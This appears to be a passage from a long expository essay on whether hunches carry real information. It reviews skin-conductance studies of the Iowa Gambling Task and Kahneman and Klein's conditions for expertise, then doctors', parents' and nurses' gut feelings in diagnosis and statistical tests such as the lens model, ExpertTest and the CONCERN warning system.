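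Another explanation of the patients' behaviour involves no bodily signal. Because the bad decks start well, a successful player has to abandon a choice that has been paying off. Maia and McClelland cite an experiment by Fellows and Farah, who reordered the cards to remove the bad decks' early advantage. Patients with ventromedial damage then did as well overall as healthy people, which suggests that they had trouble switching away from decks that had started well. Bechara and colleagues answered that switching requires a "stop" signal and that this signal is itself a somatic marker. They added that patients do leave a bad deck after a loss, but return to it sooner and more often than other people do.

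That answer reconciles the hypothesis with the results from the reordered decks, but it also implies that people's bodies should respond before they choose an option that has recently turned bad. Wright and Rakow (2023), in *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities*, tested this in two experiments with 36 healthy people each. In the first, players chose repeatedly between two "money machines". One always had a 50% chance of winning, while the other had a 70% chance for 40 rounds and then, without warning, a 30% chance. Players found the better machine and adjusted when the odds changed, though they chose less well after the switch than before it. Skin conductance before a choice did not reliably predict whether they would choose the better machine, and the second, longer experiment gave the same result.

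### Which comes first?

Maia and McClelland did not measure skin conductance, so bodily signals might still have appeared before the knowledge the study detected. Fernie and Tunney repeated the experiment and measured skin conductance. They tested 32 people playing for real money, asking half of them the open questions and the other half the detailed ones.

After about 40 cards, most players knew enough to choose well. They had no significant preference for the good decks, C and D, until they showed that knowledge, and then developed a clear one. Skin responses before a choice did not distinguish good decks from bad ones at either stage. Few players understood the game fully. Most rated all four decks negatively but C and D less so, which was enough to guide good choices.

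The figure of 40 cards depends on how knowledge is scored. Players who answered the open questions first expressed their first correct hunch at card 43 on average, or at card 73 if a hunch counts only when the player never loses it again. Fernie and Tunney used the first, more lenient rule for the open questions but a strict one for the detailed questions. The lenient rule would have put the first knowledge on the detailed questions at about card 22. An experimenter can thus move the measured start of knowledge by 20 or 30 cards just by changing the scoring rule. That is as long as the whole period before knowledge in which somatic markers would have to appear.

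Penalties from the bad decks did provoke larger skin responses before players showed knowledge than afterwards. Fernie and Tunney think this might be the first step towards a somatic marker. It might also be a simple reaction to losing a lot of money unexpectedly. The response came after the choice, when the player could already see the loss.

Other evidence on the order of events is mixed. Fernie and Tunney describe a study by Gutbrod and colleagues in which healthy players made good choices long before their skin responses differed between the decks, the reverse of what Damasio's account predicts. Fernie and Tunney also cite studies of patients with spinal cord damage and with failure of the autonomic nervous system, which controls sweating and heart rate, as evidence that people can learn the game without these bodily responses. But people with amnesia can learn it too, if the result follows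 soon after each choice. Their success is hard to explain if good play depends on consciously remembering each deck's past results, though it does not show that the body supplies that information instead.

### Pooling the studies

*Sweating the small stuff* (Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 20 studies of skin conductance and the Iowa Gambling Task, covering 1,364 healthy people. Its two meta-analyses differ in the strength of their evidence.

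Across fifteen of the studies, with 1,147 people, skin responses before a choice correlated with success in the game (r = .22). Nearly all of these studies measured how much more strongly a player's skin responded before bad decks than before good ones. Differences in skin response accounted for about 5% of the variation in how well people played. Simonovic and colleagues found no sign of publication bias in the correlation. It does not show that the responses helped anyone play well, because working out the game might itself have made players sweat more over risky choices.

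Eight studies, with 678 people, directly compared bodily responses before choices from good and bad decks. Responses were stronger before bad decks, but the difference was only r = .10. Two studies with 12 people each found effects of .73 and .77, while the largest, with 445 people, found .09. Few small studies found no effect, as one would expect if researchers or journals had left disappointing results unpublished. Simonovic and colleagues think publication bias is likely here, so the real difference may be even smaller.

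Small experiments cannot reliably detect an effect of this size. A study needs about 780 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .10. With 32 people, as in Fernie and Tunney's experiment, the chance is below one in ten. Their failure to find a difference is therefore weak evidence that none exists. The ten healthy players in the 1997 experiment were also too few to establish a difference.

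### A disgusting picture

If feelings about the decks steer choices, then attaching an irrelevant feeling to a deck should steer them too. Priolo, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024) tested this with 134 people in *Normatively irrelevant disgust interferes with decision under uncertainty*. One group of 46 played the ordinary game. The others also saw a disgusting picture that had no bearing on the money, 46 of them whenever they chose a bad deck and 42 whenever they chose a good one.

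Disgust attached to the good decks made people choose them less often, but only in about the first 20 cards. Attaching it to the bad decks did not improve their choices. The harm was modest, and the difference from the ordinary game was barely statistically significant in each of the first two blocks of ten cards.

Priolo and colleagues suggest that players relied on the feeling while they knew little about the decks and learned to put up with it once the results became clear. Players may also have got used to the picture, since the experimenters showed the same one every time. Disgust on the bad decks made no difference, and the researchers suggest this was because people discounted a signal that seemed unrelated to the game. Irrelevant feelings can last longer when they matter more to the person. In an earlier experiment that Priolo and colleagues cite, people with a spider phobia avoided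 any deck that came with pictures of spiders, so they played better when the pictures were on the bad decks.

In an analysis of 94 players, neither skin responses nor heart rate before a choice differed between good and bad decks in any group, yet players of the ordinary game still learned to prefer the good decks. Priolo and colleagues had predicted that misplaced disgust would prevent useful somatic markers from forming, and they treat the lack of a difference in the group shown a disgusting picture as confirmation. But the picture cannot explain that result, because players of the ordinary game showed no difference either.

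### What a skin response reveals

Even a reliable difference between decks would be hard to interpret, because the bad decks of the original game are also more volatile. Results from deck B have a standard deviation of $375 a card, compared with $75 for deck D. A player whose palms sweat before taking a card from B may sense that it is a losing deck, or may just be bracing for a big win or loss.

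Maia and McClelland describe an experiment that separated the two possibilities. Tomb and colleagues changed the payoffs so that the good decks had the larger swings. Players then showed stronger skin responses before choosing the good decks, but still chose them more often. The Iowa group proposed that these responses were positive markers, while those in the original game had been negative. That may be true, but skin conductance rises with both excitement and dread, so an observer could not tell from it alone whether the player should take the card. Maia and McClelland note that the Iowa group had produced no other bodily measure that could settle this.

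Skin conductance is therefore a poor measure of what someone knows. It shows that a choice matters to the player, but not which option the player favors or why, and there is no solid evidence that it distinguishes good options from bad ones before the player can. Asking players directly works better. In Maia and McClelland's experiment, players identified a good bet more reliably when asked which deck they would keep than they did through their choices, partly because people go on sampling decks they already distrust.

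Skin responses might still carry information that players' answers leave out. Fernie and Tunney describe a study by Guillaume and colleagues in which 30 people played the game and answered detailed questions at the end. Players did better if they had more accurate knowledge, and also if their skin responded more strongly before bad decks than before good ones. The two measures were not correlated, as one would expect if skin responses carried separate information. With 30 people, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate correlation, and questions at the end cannot establish what a player knew at card 30. A convincing test would record skin responses and stated knowledge before each choice, in hundreds of players, using decks whose volatility did not reveal their value.

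## When can an expert's hunch be trusted?

Sweating palms are a poor guide to whether a hunch is sound, and the person who has the hunch may be unable to defend it. An observer can still ask how that person could have learned it, as Kahneman and Klein (2009) recommended in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. Gary Klein had spent much of his career promoting expert intuition in business, while Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his running experiments in which intuition failed. The two psychologists had expected to disagree, but they ended up agreeing on most of the important points.

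### Fire commanders, nurses and officer candidates

Klein developed his view by studying fire commanders, who have to act before they have time to compare plans. Most commanders came up with only one option, though Klein and his colleagues had expected them to narrow the choice to two. A commander recognised the kind of fire, thought of a plausible plan and imagined carrying it out. If the imagined plan went wrong, the commander adjusted it or moved on to the next most plausible one.

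Crandall and Getchell-Reiter (1993) found something similar among nurses in neonatal intensive care, who could detect life-threatening infections in babies before blood tests came back positive but could not at first say how. The researchers went through particular cases with them and identified a range of cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so general medical knowledge would have misled the nurses. After nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, researchers turned them into a training programme.

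Kahneman's scepticism began in the Israeli army in the 1950s, where he assessed candidates for officer training. After watching candidates in field tests and interviewing them, he felt sure he could predict how well they would do. Statistics from the officer school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing, yet he felt just as sure about each new candidate, an effect he called the illusion of validity.

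In a 1954 book, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared human forecasters, mostly clinical psychologists, with simple statistical formulas. The formulas did better in almost every case, although they used only part of the information the humans had. Grove and colleagues (2000) later analysed 136 such comparisons. The formulas did better in 63, the humans did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference.

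Goldberg (1970) showed that noise explains part of this gap. He asked 29 clinicians to classify patients as psychotic or neurotic from personality test scores, and fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements. On new patients, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated. Its only medical knowledge was the clinician's own habits, which it applied the same way every time. If the clinicians' departures from those habits had contained much useful information, ignoring them would have made the predictions worse.

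The two traditions also judged experts by different standards. Researchers in Klein's tradition compared practitioners with their best colleagues, while those in Kahneman's compared them with the best available formula. An experienced clinician can do better than a novice but still be less accurate than a formula.

### Valid cues and a chance to learn them

Kahneman and Klein accepted the economist Herbert Simon's account of skilled intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation calls up something stored in memory. On this account, a hunch can be skilled only if the setting's cues reliably predict its outcomes (high environmental validity) and the person has had the chance to learn those cues through long practice and quick, clear feedback.

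A nurse on a neonatal ward meets both conditions. Babies with infections show early signs, and the nurse sees many babies and soon learns from blood tests which worries were justified. A stock picker gets even quicker feedback, because prices change all day, but fails the first condition. If public information showed which shares were about to rise, buyers would already have pushed up the price. Practice therefore cannot teach a stock picker to spot these shares, though a lucky run can convince them that it has.

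Cues can be highly valid even when outcomes are uncertain. Good poker players lose many hands, but the cards and the betting contain information about which bets are favourable. People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, which gave them the disease he had predicted.

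Strong confidence does not show that either condition holds. People feel sure when their information fits together, even if it is flimsy or repetitive, and a lucky guess can feel the same as a skilled judgement. Skill in one task also may not carry over to another. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a firm will sell its products but unable to tell whether its shares are underpriced. Kahneman and Klein think most professions combine tasks people do with skill and tasks they don't, so the conditions apply to particular tasks rather than to whole professions.

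It can be hard to know in advance whether a setting has valid cues. When Philip Tetlock began a long study of political forecasts, it was not obvious that experts would make long-range predictions no better than newspaper readers would. The conditions are even harder to apply to moral judgements, where no later event plainly shows who was right.

### Doctors' suspicions of cancer

General practitioners (GPs) meet the conditions only in part. Serious diseases often have early signs, but a GP sees few cases of each disease. GPs do get constant practice with ordinary illness, however. *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children* (Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues, 2012) cites research suggesting that a doctor's gut feeling depends above all on knowing what is normal. If so, a GP could learn to notice that something is wrong without having seen many patients with the disease.

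*Understanding the role of GPs' gut feelings in diagnosing cancer* (Friedemann Smith, Drew and colleagues, 2020) combined four European studies. GPs had a gut feeling about 3,155 patients, of whom 199 (6.3%) turned out to have cancer. Of the 14,265 other patients, 249 (1.7%) had cancer. After weighting the studies, the researchers estimated that the odds of cancer were 4.24 times as high when a GP had a gut feeling (95% confidence interval 2.26 to 7.94).

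The studies disagreed more than chance would explain, mainly because of one from Denmark with an odds ratio of only 1.94. Its patients were all on a special referral pathway for possible cancer, so their GPs had presumably been worried about all of them, including those in the comparison group. That would make a gut feeling look less informative than it is. Without that study, the combined odds ratio rises to 5.43 and the other three studies agree closely.

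Those three studies recorded whether the GP suspected cancer or serious disease, and a GP may suspect cancer for reasons that are easy to state, such as blood in the urine. The estimate may therefore reflect explicit reasoning as much as gut reactions. It is also about the same size as the odds ratio of 4.3 that Friedemann Smith and colleagues quote for weight loss as a sign of lung cancer.

Oliva-Fanlo, March and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective Observational Study on the Prevalence and Diagnostic Value*, measured gut feelings more directly. In four Spanish provinces, 155 GPs filled in a validated questionnaire after seeing 1,487 patients who had come about a new problem. The GPs felt a sense of alarm in 22% of consultations and of reassurance in 75%. The researchers then searched the medical records for new diagnoses.

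Two months later, 64 of the 1,385 patients the researchers could follow (4.6%) had been diagnosed with cancer or another serious disease. The GPs had felt alarm about 59% of these patients (the alarm's sensitivity) and no alarm about 79% of the rest (its specificity). Both figures cover all serious diseases together because only nine patients had been diagnosed with cancer even after six months, too few to analyse separately.

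The true sensitivity may be lower. GPs ordered more tests and made more referrals after feeling alarmed, so they were more likely to find a disease in those patients within two months. Oliva-Fanlo and colleagues also suspect that taking part made the GPs more wary than usual, which would have added false alarms.

### Why most alarms are false

Only about 12% of the Spanish GPs' alarms were followed by a serious diagnosis within two months. Serious disease is rare among GPs' patients, so most alarms are false, as they were for the invented tester of chatbot updates. If a proportion p of patients has the disease, the share of alarms that are correct, called the positive predictive value, is

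PPV = (sensitivity × p) / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)].

For the Spanish GPs, this is (0.593 × 0.046) / (0.593 × 0.046 + 0.206 × 0.954), or 12.2%. The table applies the same sensitivity and specificity to 10,000 patients at three disease frequencies.

| Patients with the disease | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (0.5%) | 30 | 2,050 | 1.4% |
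| 460 (4.6%) | 273 | 1,965 | 12.2% |
| 2,000 (20%) | 1,186 | 1,648 | 42% |

The doctors are equally good at telling ill patients from healthy ones in every row. When the disease is rare, there are so many healthy patients that even a modest rate of false alarms among them produces more false alarms than correct ones. For most alarms to be correct, the likelihood ratio (how many times more often an alarm occurs in ill patients than in healthy ones) must exceed the odds against the disease. At a prevalence of 4.6%, those odds are about 21 to 1, but the Spanish GPs' likelihood ratio was just under 3.

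Their alarm was still useful, because the 22% of patients who alarmed a GP included 59% of those with a serious disease. A practice with time to look again at only a fifth of its patients would do much better to choose these than to choose at random. The GPs' sense of reassurance deserves more caution. About 97.5% of the patients who reassured their GP had no serious diagnosis at two months, compared with 95.4% of all patients. GPs had felt reassured about roughly 26 of the 64 patients who did have a serious diagnosis.

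### A child who does not seem seriously ill

Van den Bruel and colleagues studied a hunch much like that of the nurse who worries about a patient with a normal chart. Doctors in Flanders, Belgium, saw 3,890 children with acute illnesses and recorded their clinical impression of each, meaning whether the illness seemed serious from the history and examination. They also recorded whether they felt that something was wrong, even if they were unsure why.

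The doctors' clinical impression was that 3,369 of the children were not seriously ill. Six of these children were later admitted to hospital with a serious infection. The doctors had a gut feeling about two of the six, and also about 44 children who turned out to have no serious infection. Acting on the feeling could therefore have caught two of the missed cases, along with 44 false alarms.

The feeling occurred in 33% of the children with a serious infection and 1.3% of the others, a likelihood ratio of 25.5. That makes it far more discriminating than the Spanish GPs' alarm, but only one alarm in 23 was correct because 0.2% of these children had a serious infection. The ratio is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 7.9 to 82. Only six children had a serious infection, and if the doctors had missed one more of them, the ratio would have been about 13.

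Whether 22 false alarms for each child caught is acceptable depends on what the doctor does next. Van den Bruel and colleagues warn that sending every child flagged this way to hospital could cause large numbers of unnecessary visits. They recommend a full examination, advice from a more experienced colleague, and clear instructions to the parents on what to watch for. These steps are a small burden compared with the harm of a missed case of meningitis.

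The study also suggests what the doctors were responding to. They were more likely to have a gut feeling if the child did not laugh, was breathing fast, had lost weight or had had convulsions. A parent's concern that this illness was different from earlier ones was one of the strongest influences, multiplying the odds of a gut feeling by 36. However, the researchers had told the doctors beforehand that a parent's unusual anxiety might cause such a feeling, which may have encouraged this result.

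A gut feeling was much less likely when a child had diarrhoea, although diarrhoea can be a sign of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A formal rule can correct for a blind spot like this while still using the feeling. Van den Bruel and Thompson describe a rule that treats a serious infection as unlikely only if all four warning signs are absent: a gut feeling, shortness of breath, a temperature above 39.5°C, and diarrhoea in a child aged between one and two and a half. The rule flags 97% of children with serious infections and clears 87% of the others.

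### Does experience improve a doctor's hunches?

If doctors learn these feelings through practice, experienced doctors should have more accurate ones. Friedemann Smith and colleagues describe a Dutch study that fits this prediction. When GPs with more than 15 years' experience referred patients because of a gut feeling, 43% of those patients were diagnosed with cancer within three months, compared with 26% for less experienced GPs.

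Studies of children give less support to the idea that experience makes gut feelings more accurate. Van den Bruel and colleagues found that experienced doctors less often had gut feelings separate from their ordinary assessment, and that these feelings were no more accurate than those of less experienced doctors. They suggest that doctors gradually learn to recognise the cues consciously and include them in that assessment. Urbane, Gaidule-Logina and colleagues (2019), in *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, studied 162 children with fever in an emergency department in Riga, Latvia. The likelihood ratio was 4.9 for qualified paediatricians' gut feelings and 2.4 for trainees', but the study was too small to establish a difference.

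Years of work are only a rough measure of the opportunity to learn that Kahneman and Klein had in mind. A GP who seldom hears what happened to patients can practise for decades with little of the feedback that would improve their hunches.

### What parents and patients notice

A parent may never have seen sepsis but has spent years learning how their own child behaves. Mills, Lin and colleagues tested whether that knowledge helps in hospital in *When a parent is worried that their child is getting worse, listen!* (2025). Staff at an Australian health service asked parents and other carers, "Are you worried your child is getting worse?" each time they took a child's vital signs after the first assessment. They recorded nearly 190,000 answers about more than 24,000 children, and fewer than 5% of carers reported a concern.

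Of the children whose carers were worried, 6.9% went into intensive care, compared with 1.8% of the others. In about 19% of cases, the worry came before any abnormal vital sign, typically by more than seven hours. We would expect this pattern if parents notice something the monitors do not yet measure.

Much of the association disappeared when the researchers adjusted for vital signs, urgency on arrival and other factors. The odds ratio for intensive care fell from 4.04 to 1.72, according to a review on the paediatrics website Don't Forget the Bubbles. The confidence interval, from 1.40 to 2.11, still excludes no effect, so the parents' worry did add something to the record. But staff also followed up parents' concerns, which may have led to some admissions. HealthDay's *Caregiver concern can be key to identifying critical illness in hospitalized children* (2025) reports that only 24,239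 of 73,845 eligible children had a recorded answer. If staff asked more often about children who looked ill, the results may not apply to the rest.

Parents' concern was much less informative in Riga than in the Flemish research. About two thirds of the parents in Riga told Urbane and colleagues that this illness was different from earlier ones, and the likelihood ratio was only 1.4. *Patients' gut feelings seem useful in primary care professionals' decision making* (Stolper, van de Wiel and colleagues, 2022) gives the Flemish ratio as 14.4. The settings may explain part of the gap. Most parents who take a feverish child to an emergency department are already worried, so their worry does little to distinguish the sickest children from the rest.

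Researchers know less about patients' feelings about their own health. Stolper and colleagues interviewed 30 doctors, nurses and reception staff in the Netherlands and Belgium, most of whom found these feelings useful. Patients said things like "this is not how I am normally", which prompted staff to ask more questions. One GP admitted being more willing to prescribe antibiotics to a worried patient. The interviews show that patients' hunches influence treatment, but the researchers did not check how often the hunches were right.

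### Is the hunch already in the notes?

The main weakness of these studies is that a gut feeling may come only from signs already in the notes, such as a wheeze. In Riga, doctors had a gut feeling about 23 of the 46 children with serious bacterial infections, and 21 of those 23 also had at least one recognised warning sign, such as drowsiness or rapid breathing.

The strongest evidence for this concern comes from Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues (2018), in *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions*. GPs and nurses in England assessed 8,394 children with coughs and respiratory infections. In 20% of cases, they had a gut feeling that something was wrong. Of these children, 1.8% were admitted to hospital within 30 days, compared with 0.7% of the others (odds ratio 2.47). After the researchers adjusted for other recorded features, including wheezing and recession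 (the skin between or below the ribs sucking inwards with each breath), the odds ratio fell to 1.11 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.89), so the gut feeling may have added nothing beyond those features.

Gut feelings still had a large effect on treatment. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 82% of the children who gave them a gut feeling and to 26% of the others, and much of that difference remained after adjustment for recorded symptoms. Turnbull and colleagues suggest that some clinicians overvalue the feeling, and that it often stands in for symptoms and signs they could assess directly.

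These results do not directly contradict the Flemish ones, because the English clinicians were answering a broader question. A feeling that clinicians report for one child in five probably includes many ordinary judgements that a child is ill. Turnbull and colleagues also looked at 242 children who gave clinicians a gut feeling despite seeming only mildly ill, which is closer to the Flemish definition. They found no clear link with admission, but at the average admission rate only about two of these children would have been admitted, so the comparison had little chance of detecting one.

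The Spanish study adjusted for much less. Its odds ratio of 5.3 adjusts for the patient's age and sex, the type and length of the visit, and whether the patient had at least one symptom from a list associated with cancer. Sixty per cent of patients had such a symptom. A patient with a slight cough and one coughing blood would both count as having a symptom, so the GP's alarm could still reflect a difference that any doctor would write down.

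In the study by Turnbull and colleagues, by contrast, clinicians completed a structured form, and the researchers examined 61 variables, far more than a busy GP would normally write down. A gut feeling might add a good deal to ordinary notes even if it adds nothing to such a form. One GP quoted by Friedemann Smith and colleagues described patients whose skin had turned "a magnolia colour", a change the GP could notice only by knowing the patient well. Doctors seldom record cues like this, so neither a colleague reading the notes nor a formula based on the notes can use them.

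## How can one test whether a hunch adds anything to the recorded data?

The English study of children with coughs tested a gut feeling by adjusting for the features that clinicians had recorded. If the formula used for such an adjustment makes poor use of the recorded data, a hunch can seem to add information that the record already contained. Psychologists and statisticians have looked for better ways to compare a person's judgement with the data, and one team has built a hospital warning system based on nurses' unspoken concern.

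### The lens model

Psychologists have used Egon Brunswik's lens model since the 1950s to study how people make predictions. It treats a judgement and the outcome as depending on the same cues. In one example from *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, physicians judged the severity of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, from patients' biopsy slides. Researchers compared these judgements with how long the patients lived. In a study like this, researchers can fit one linear formula (a weighted sum of the cues) to the survival times and another to the judgements.

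The lens model equation then splits the judge's accuracy into two parts:

r = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

Here r is the correlation between the judgements and the outcomes. Re is the correlation between the outcomes and their formula's predictions, which measures how predictable the outcomes are from the cues. Rs is the correlation between the judgements and their formula's predictions, which measures how consistently the judge follows a linear rule. G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions, and it is high when the judge weights the cues roughly as the outcome formula does.

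C is the correlation between the errors of the two formulas. It is positive if patients tend to do worse than the cues predict when the physician is more pessimistic than the formula for the physician's judgments predicts. C therefore measures any association between the physician's judgments and the outcomes that is not captured by the linear formulas.

Suppose that Re and Rs are both 0.8, G is 0.9 and C is 0.2. The first part of the equation is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.576. Each square root is 0.6, so the second part is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.072. The sum of the two parts, r, is 0.648.

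A formula that imitated this judge with perfect consistency would have an accuracy of G × Re = 0.72. It would be more accurate than the judge, just as Goldberg's formulas outperformed the clinicians they imitated, but it would omit anything the judge knew beyond the cues. A researcher could keep that knowledge by adding the judge's departures from the linear rule to the best formula for the outcome. The best formula alone explains Re² = 64% of the variation in outcomes. The judge's departures explain C² = 4% of the remaining 36%, which raises the total to about 65.4%. A C of 0.2 is therefore a real but small contribution when the cues already predict the outcome well.

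In practice C is usually smaller. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined 259 judgement tasks from 78 papers and found an average C of 0.05. (The published version, from 2008, covers 249 tasks from 86 papers.) The average correlation between judgements and outcomes was 0.55, while formulas that imitated the judges would have reached 0.64.

The average C probably understates what people know in real settings. Many of the tasks were laboratory experiments in which researchers generated the outcomes from the cues, so judges had no other useful information to find. When a paper did not report C, Karelaia and Hogarth usually assumed it was zero. C was larger when judges had to find or assess the cues themselves (0.13) than when the experimenter supplied them (0.03). It was also larger for experts (0.17) than for novices (0.03). Experts were still no more accurate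 overall, partly because they weighted the recorded cues less well.

This pattern suggests that experts use information the researchers left out. But the experts may have faced more realistic tasks, with more hidden information to find, so the difference may not be due to expertise. Even a C of 0.17 explains only about 3% of the variation that the cues leave unexplained.

A positive C doesn't always point to a hidden cue, either. Very high and very low temperatures can both be dangerous, and a linear formula cannot represent that pattern. A doctor who knows the pattern will do better than the formula, which makes C positive even though the temperature is on the chart. A nonlinear formula could capture the same pattern without the doctor's help.

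### Swapping the expert's predictions

Alur and colleagues avoid this problem with a test called ExpertTest, which fits no formula to the judgements or the outcomes. It can detect private information even in an expert who predicts badly. One such expert, in their toy model, registers only whether the recorded feature X and the private feature U are positive or negative.

Suppose that in the model the outcome is exactly X + U, that X is −9, −1, 1 or 9, that U is −1 or 1, and that all combinations are equally likely. An algorithm that predicts X is always off by 1, so its average squared error is 1. The expert counts X and U as 1 each if positive and −1 each if negative, and predicts the total. When X is 9 and U is 1, the outcome is 10 but the expert predicts 2. The expert's average squared error across all cases is 32.

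Suppose X is 9 in two cases, but the outcome is 10 in the first and 8 in the second. The algorithm predicts 9 for both, so it can't tell them apart. The expert predicts 2 and 0, which are both far too low but in the right order. Swapping these predictions would raise the expert's total squared error from 128 to 136. An expert who registered only the sign of X would have predicted the same number for both cases, so a swap would have changed nothing.

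ExpertTest repeats such swaps many times on real data. The researcher first pairs cases whose records are identical, or as similar as possible, and calculates the expert's error across all the pairs. A computer then gives each pair a 50% chance of having the expert's two predictions swapped, leaving the records and outcomes unchanged. It repeats this process to create, say, 1,000 artificial data sets. The p-value is roughly the share of these in which the expert does better than in the real data, with ties broken at random.

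If the expert relies only on the record, plus moods and quirks unrelated to the outcome, the two predictions in a pair could just as easily have been swapped. The real predictions should then look like just another shuffled set. If they are more accurate than nearly all the shuffled sets, the expert probably used information about the outcome that the record lacks.

The test works best when the record is short. Two patients can easily match on nine simple measurements, but hardly any will match on several hundred. With a long record, the researcher has to pair patients whose records differ, and that difference can be mistaken for private knowledge.

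### Patients with internal bleeding

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three American hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. Doctors had to decide whether to admit each patient. The usual guide is the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine features such as haemoglobin, pulse, blood pressure and whether the patient has fainted.

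The researchers treated admission as a prediction that the patient would need urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days, or go home and have to return within 30 days. About 42% of patients had one of these outcomes.

The score was more accurate than the doctors. Doctors admitted 86% of patients, and 55% of their decisions were correct. A rule of admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have admitted 80% and been correct 60% of the time. It would have admitted 98% of the patients with a bad outcome, compared with the doctors' 99%.

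ExpertTest nevertheless showed that the doctors had information the score lacked. The table gives the results for different numbers of pairs, starting with the best matches.

| Pairs of patients | Swaps that make the doctors less accurate | Swaps that make them more accurate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 0.061 |
| 250 | 12 | 1 | 0.003 |
| 500 | 21 | 2 | below 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 42 | 2 | below 0.001 |
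| 1,808 | 66 | 4 | below 0.001 |

Swapping the doctors' decisions within a pair of patients affects accuracy only if the doctors admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two had a bad outcome. This happened in 44 of the first 1,000 pairs, whose records matched exactly on all nine features. The doctors had admitted the right patient in 42 of those 44 pairs, compared with about 22 expected from guessing.

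In the first row, the p-value comes from the only six informative pairs out of 100, and the doctors were right about five of them. If they had been guessing, they would have been right about all six with probability 1/64 and about exactly five with probability 6/64. Adding the first probability to half of the second gives 4/64, or about 0.06.

The larger samples are strong evidence that the doctors knew something beyond the nine features, and no algorithm restricted to those features could recover it. They are much weaker evidence about how much more the doctors knew, because 956 of the 1,000 pairs gave no information.

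The doctors' extra knowledge may not have been a gut reaction. The score leaves out whether a patient takes blood thinners, which can make bleeding worse. A doctor who asks about blood thinners and admits a patient because of the answer is reasoning explicitly, and a hospital could add that answer to the record. To test hunches in particular, researchers would have to record the doctors' stated reasons and include them in the matching.

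Admission may also have affected the outcome, urgent treatment, because patients could receive it only in hospital. Alur and colleagues reduced this problem by counting patients who went home and had to return. It also helped that a separate specialist usually decided on the treatment. But they acknowledge that their test does not account for predictions that change the outcome.

### Advisers who try to change the outcome

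The problem is worse when the expert's whole job is to change the outcome. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to college advisers at Georgia State University. The university took part in a randomised trial of intensive advising, in which software flagged students at risk and a small team of advisers decided what to do. The advisers logged 5,269 meetings with the 520 students assigned to them and recorded which of 20 kinds of intervention they used in each meeting, such as correcting the student's schedule or recommending career counselling.

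Schechtman and colleagues checked whether an intervention was still related to a student's later grades or enrolment after accounting for the data available to an algorithm. Five kinds of intervention were, at the 5% level. Testing 20 kinds would produce about one such result by chance, or about two if each is tested against both outcomes, so some of the five may be flukes. From these results, they estimate that two out of three interventions were plausibly aimed at particular students using knowledge the algorithm lacked. The advisers' written comments support this, since they often mention money troubles, personal circumstances or career goals.

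This kind of expertise requires a relationship between the intervention and the outcome, but such a relationship doesn't prove that the expertise exists. Suppose that students whom advisers send to career counselling stay enrolled more often than similar students do. The advisers may have recognised who would benefit, but if counselling helps all students equally, choosing students at random would have produced the same result. The advisers may also have chosen students who would have stayed anyway. Schechtman and colleagues prove that observational data alone cannot establish whether experts have this kind of expertise. An experiment could help by assigning counselling at random to some students and letting advisers choose for others.

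### Reading concern from nurses' records

To test a hunch, a researcher must first know that someone had it. Doctors in the gut-feeling studies filled in forms, but a busy nurse may tell nobody. *When Nurses Worry* (Byrne, Massey and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of one hospital in which nearly 25% of calls to the emergency response team came from a nurse's worry rather than an objective trigger. It also describes research in which many nurses did not call the team even though they were concerned and knew the patient met the criteria for calling it.

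A team led by Sarah Rossetti of Columbia University built the CONCERN system to infer nurses' worry from their ordinary record-keeping. Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues (2021) explain in *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* that the system uses when and how often nurses record a measurement, but not the value they enter. It also uses comments, withheld medicines and topics in the nursing notes.

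The supplement to Rossetti (2025), *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*, gives two examples. A nurse may check a patient's vital signs every two hours when the ward requires it only every six. Or a nurse may withhold a scheduled dose of metoprolol, which slows the heart, because a patient whose heart rate is usually about 90 is hovering around 60. A rate of 60 would not alarm someone who did not know the patient.

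Comments on blood oxygen are another strong predictor. A nurse who keeps giving a patient more oxygen can keep the reading normal while the patient gets worse, so the nurse often adds a comment to alert a doctor. CONCERN combines such patterns into a green, yellow or red score every hour and shows it on the patient list that doctors and nurses see when they log in.

Rossetti and colleagues compared CONCERN with two standard warning scores based on vital signs in one statistical model. A red CONCERN score was associated with a rate of deterioration 6.69 times that of a green one. High scores on the standard scales were associated with rates 1.74 and 1.59 times as high. A red score 48 hours before a crisis was about as informative as a high standard score six hours before.

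These results suggest that nurses' behaviour carries information the vital-sign scores lack, but they are hard to interpret because the definition of deterioration included calls to the emergency team and unplanned transfers to intensive care. A worried nurse can help bring about both, so CONCERN may partly have predicted staff acting on their own worry.

### The CONCERN trial

In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) tested whether showing staff the system's score helped patients. They randomly assigned 74 units in four American hospitals to display the score or continue with usual care. They analyzed 60,893 hospital stays.

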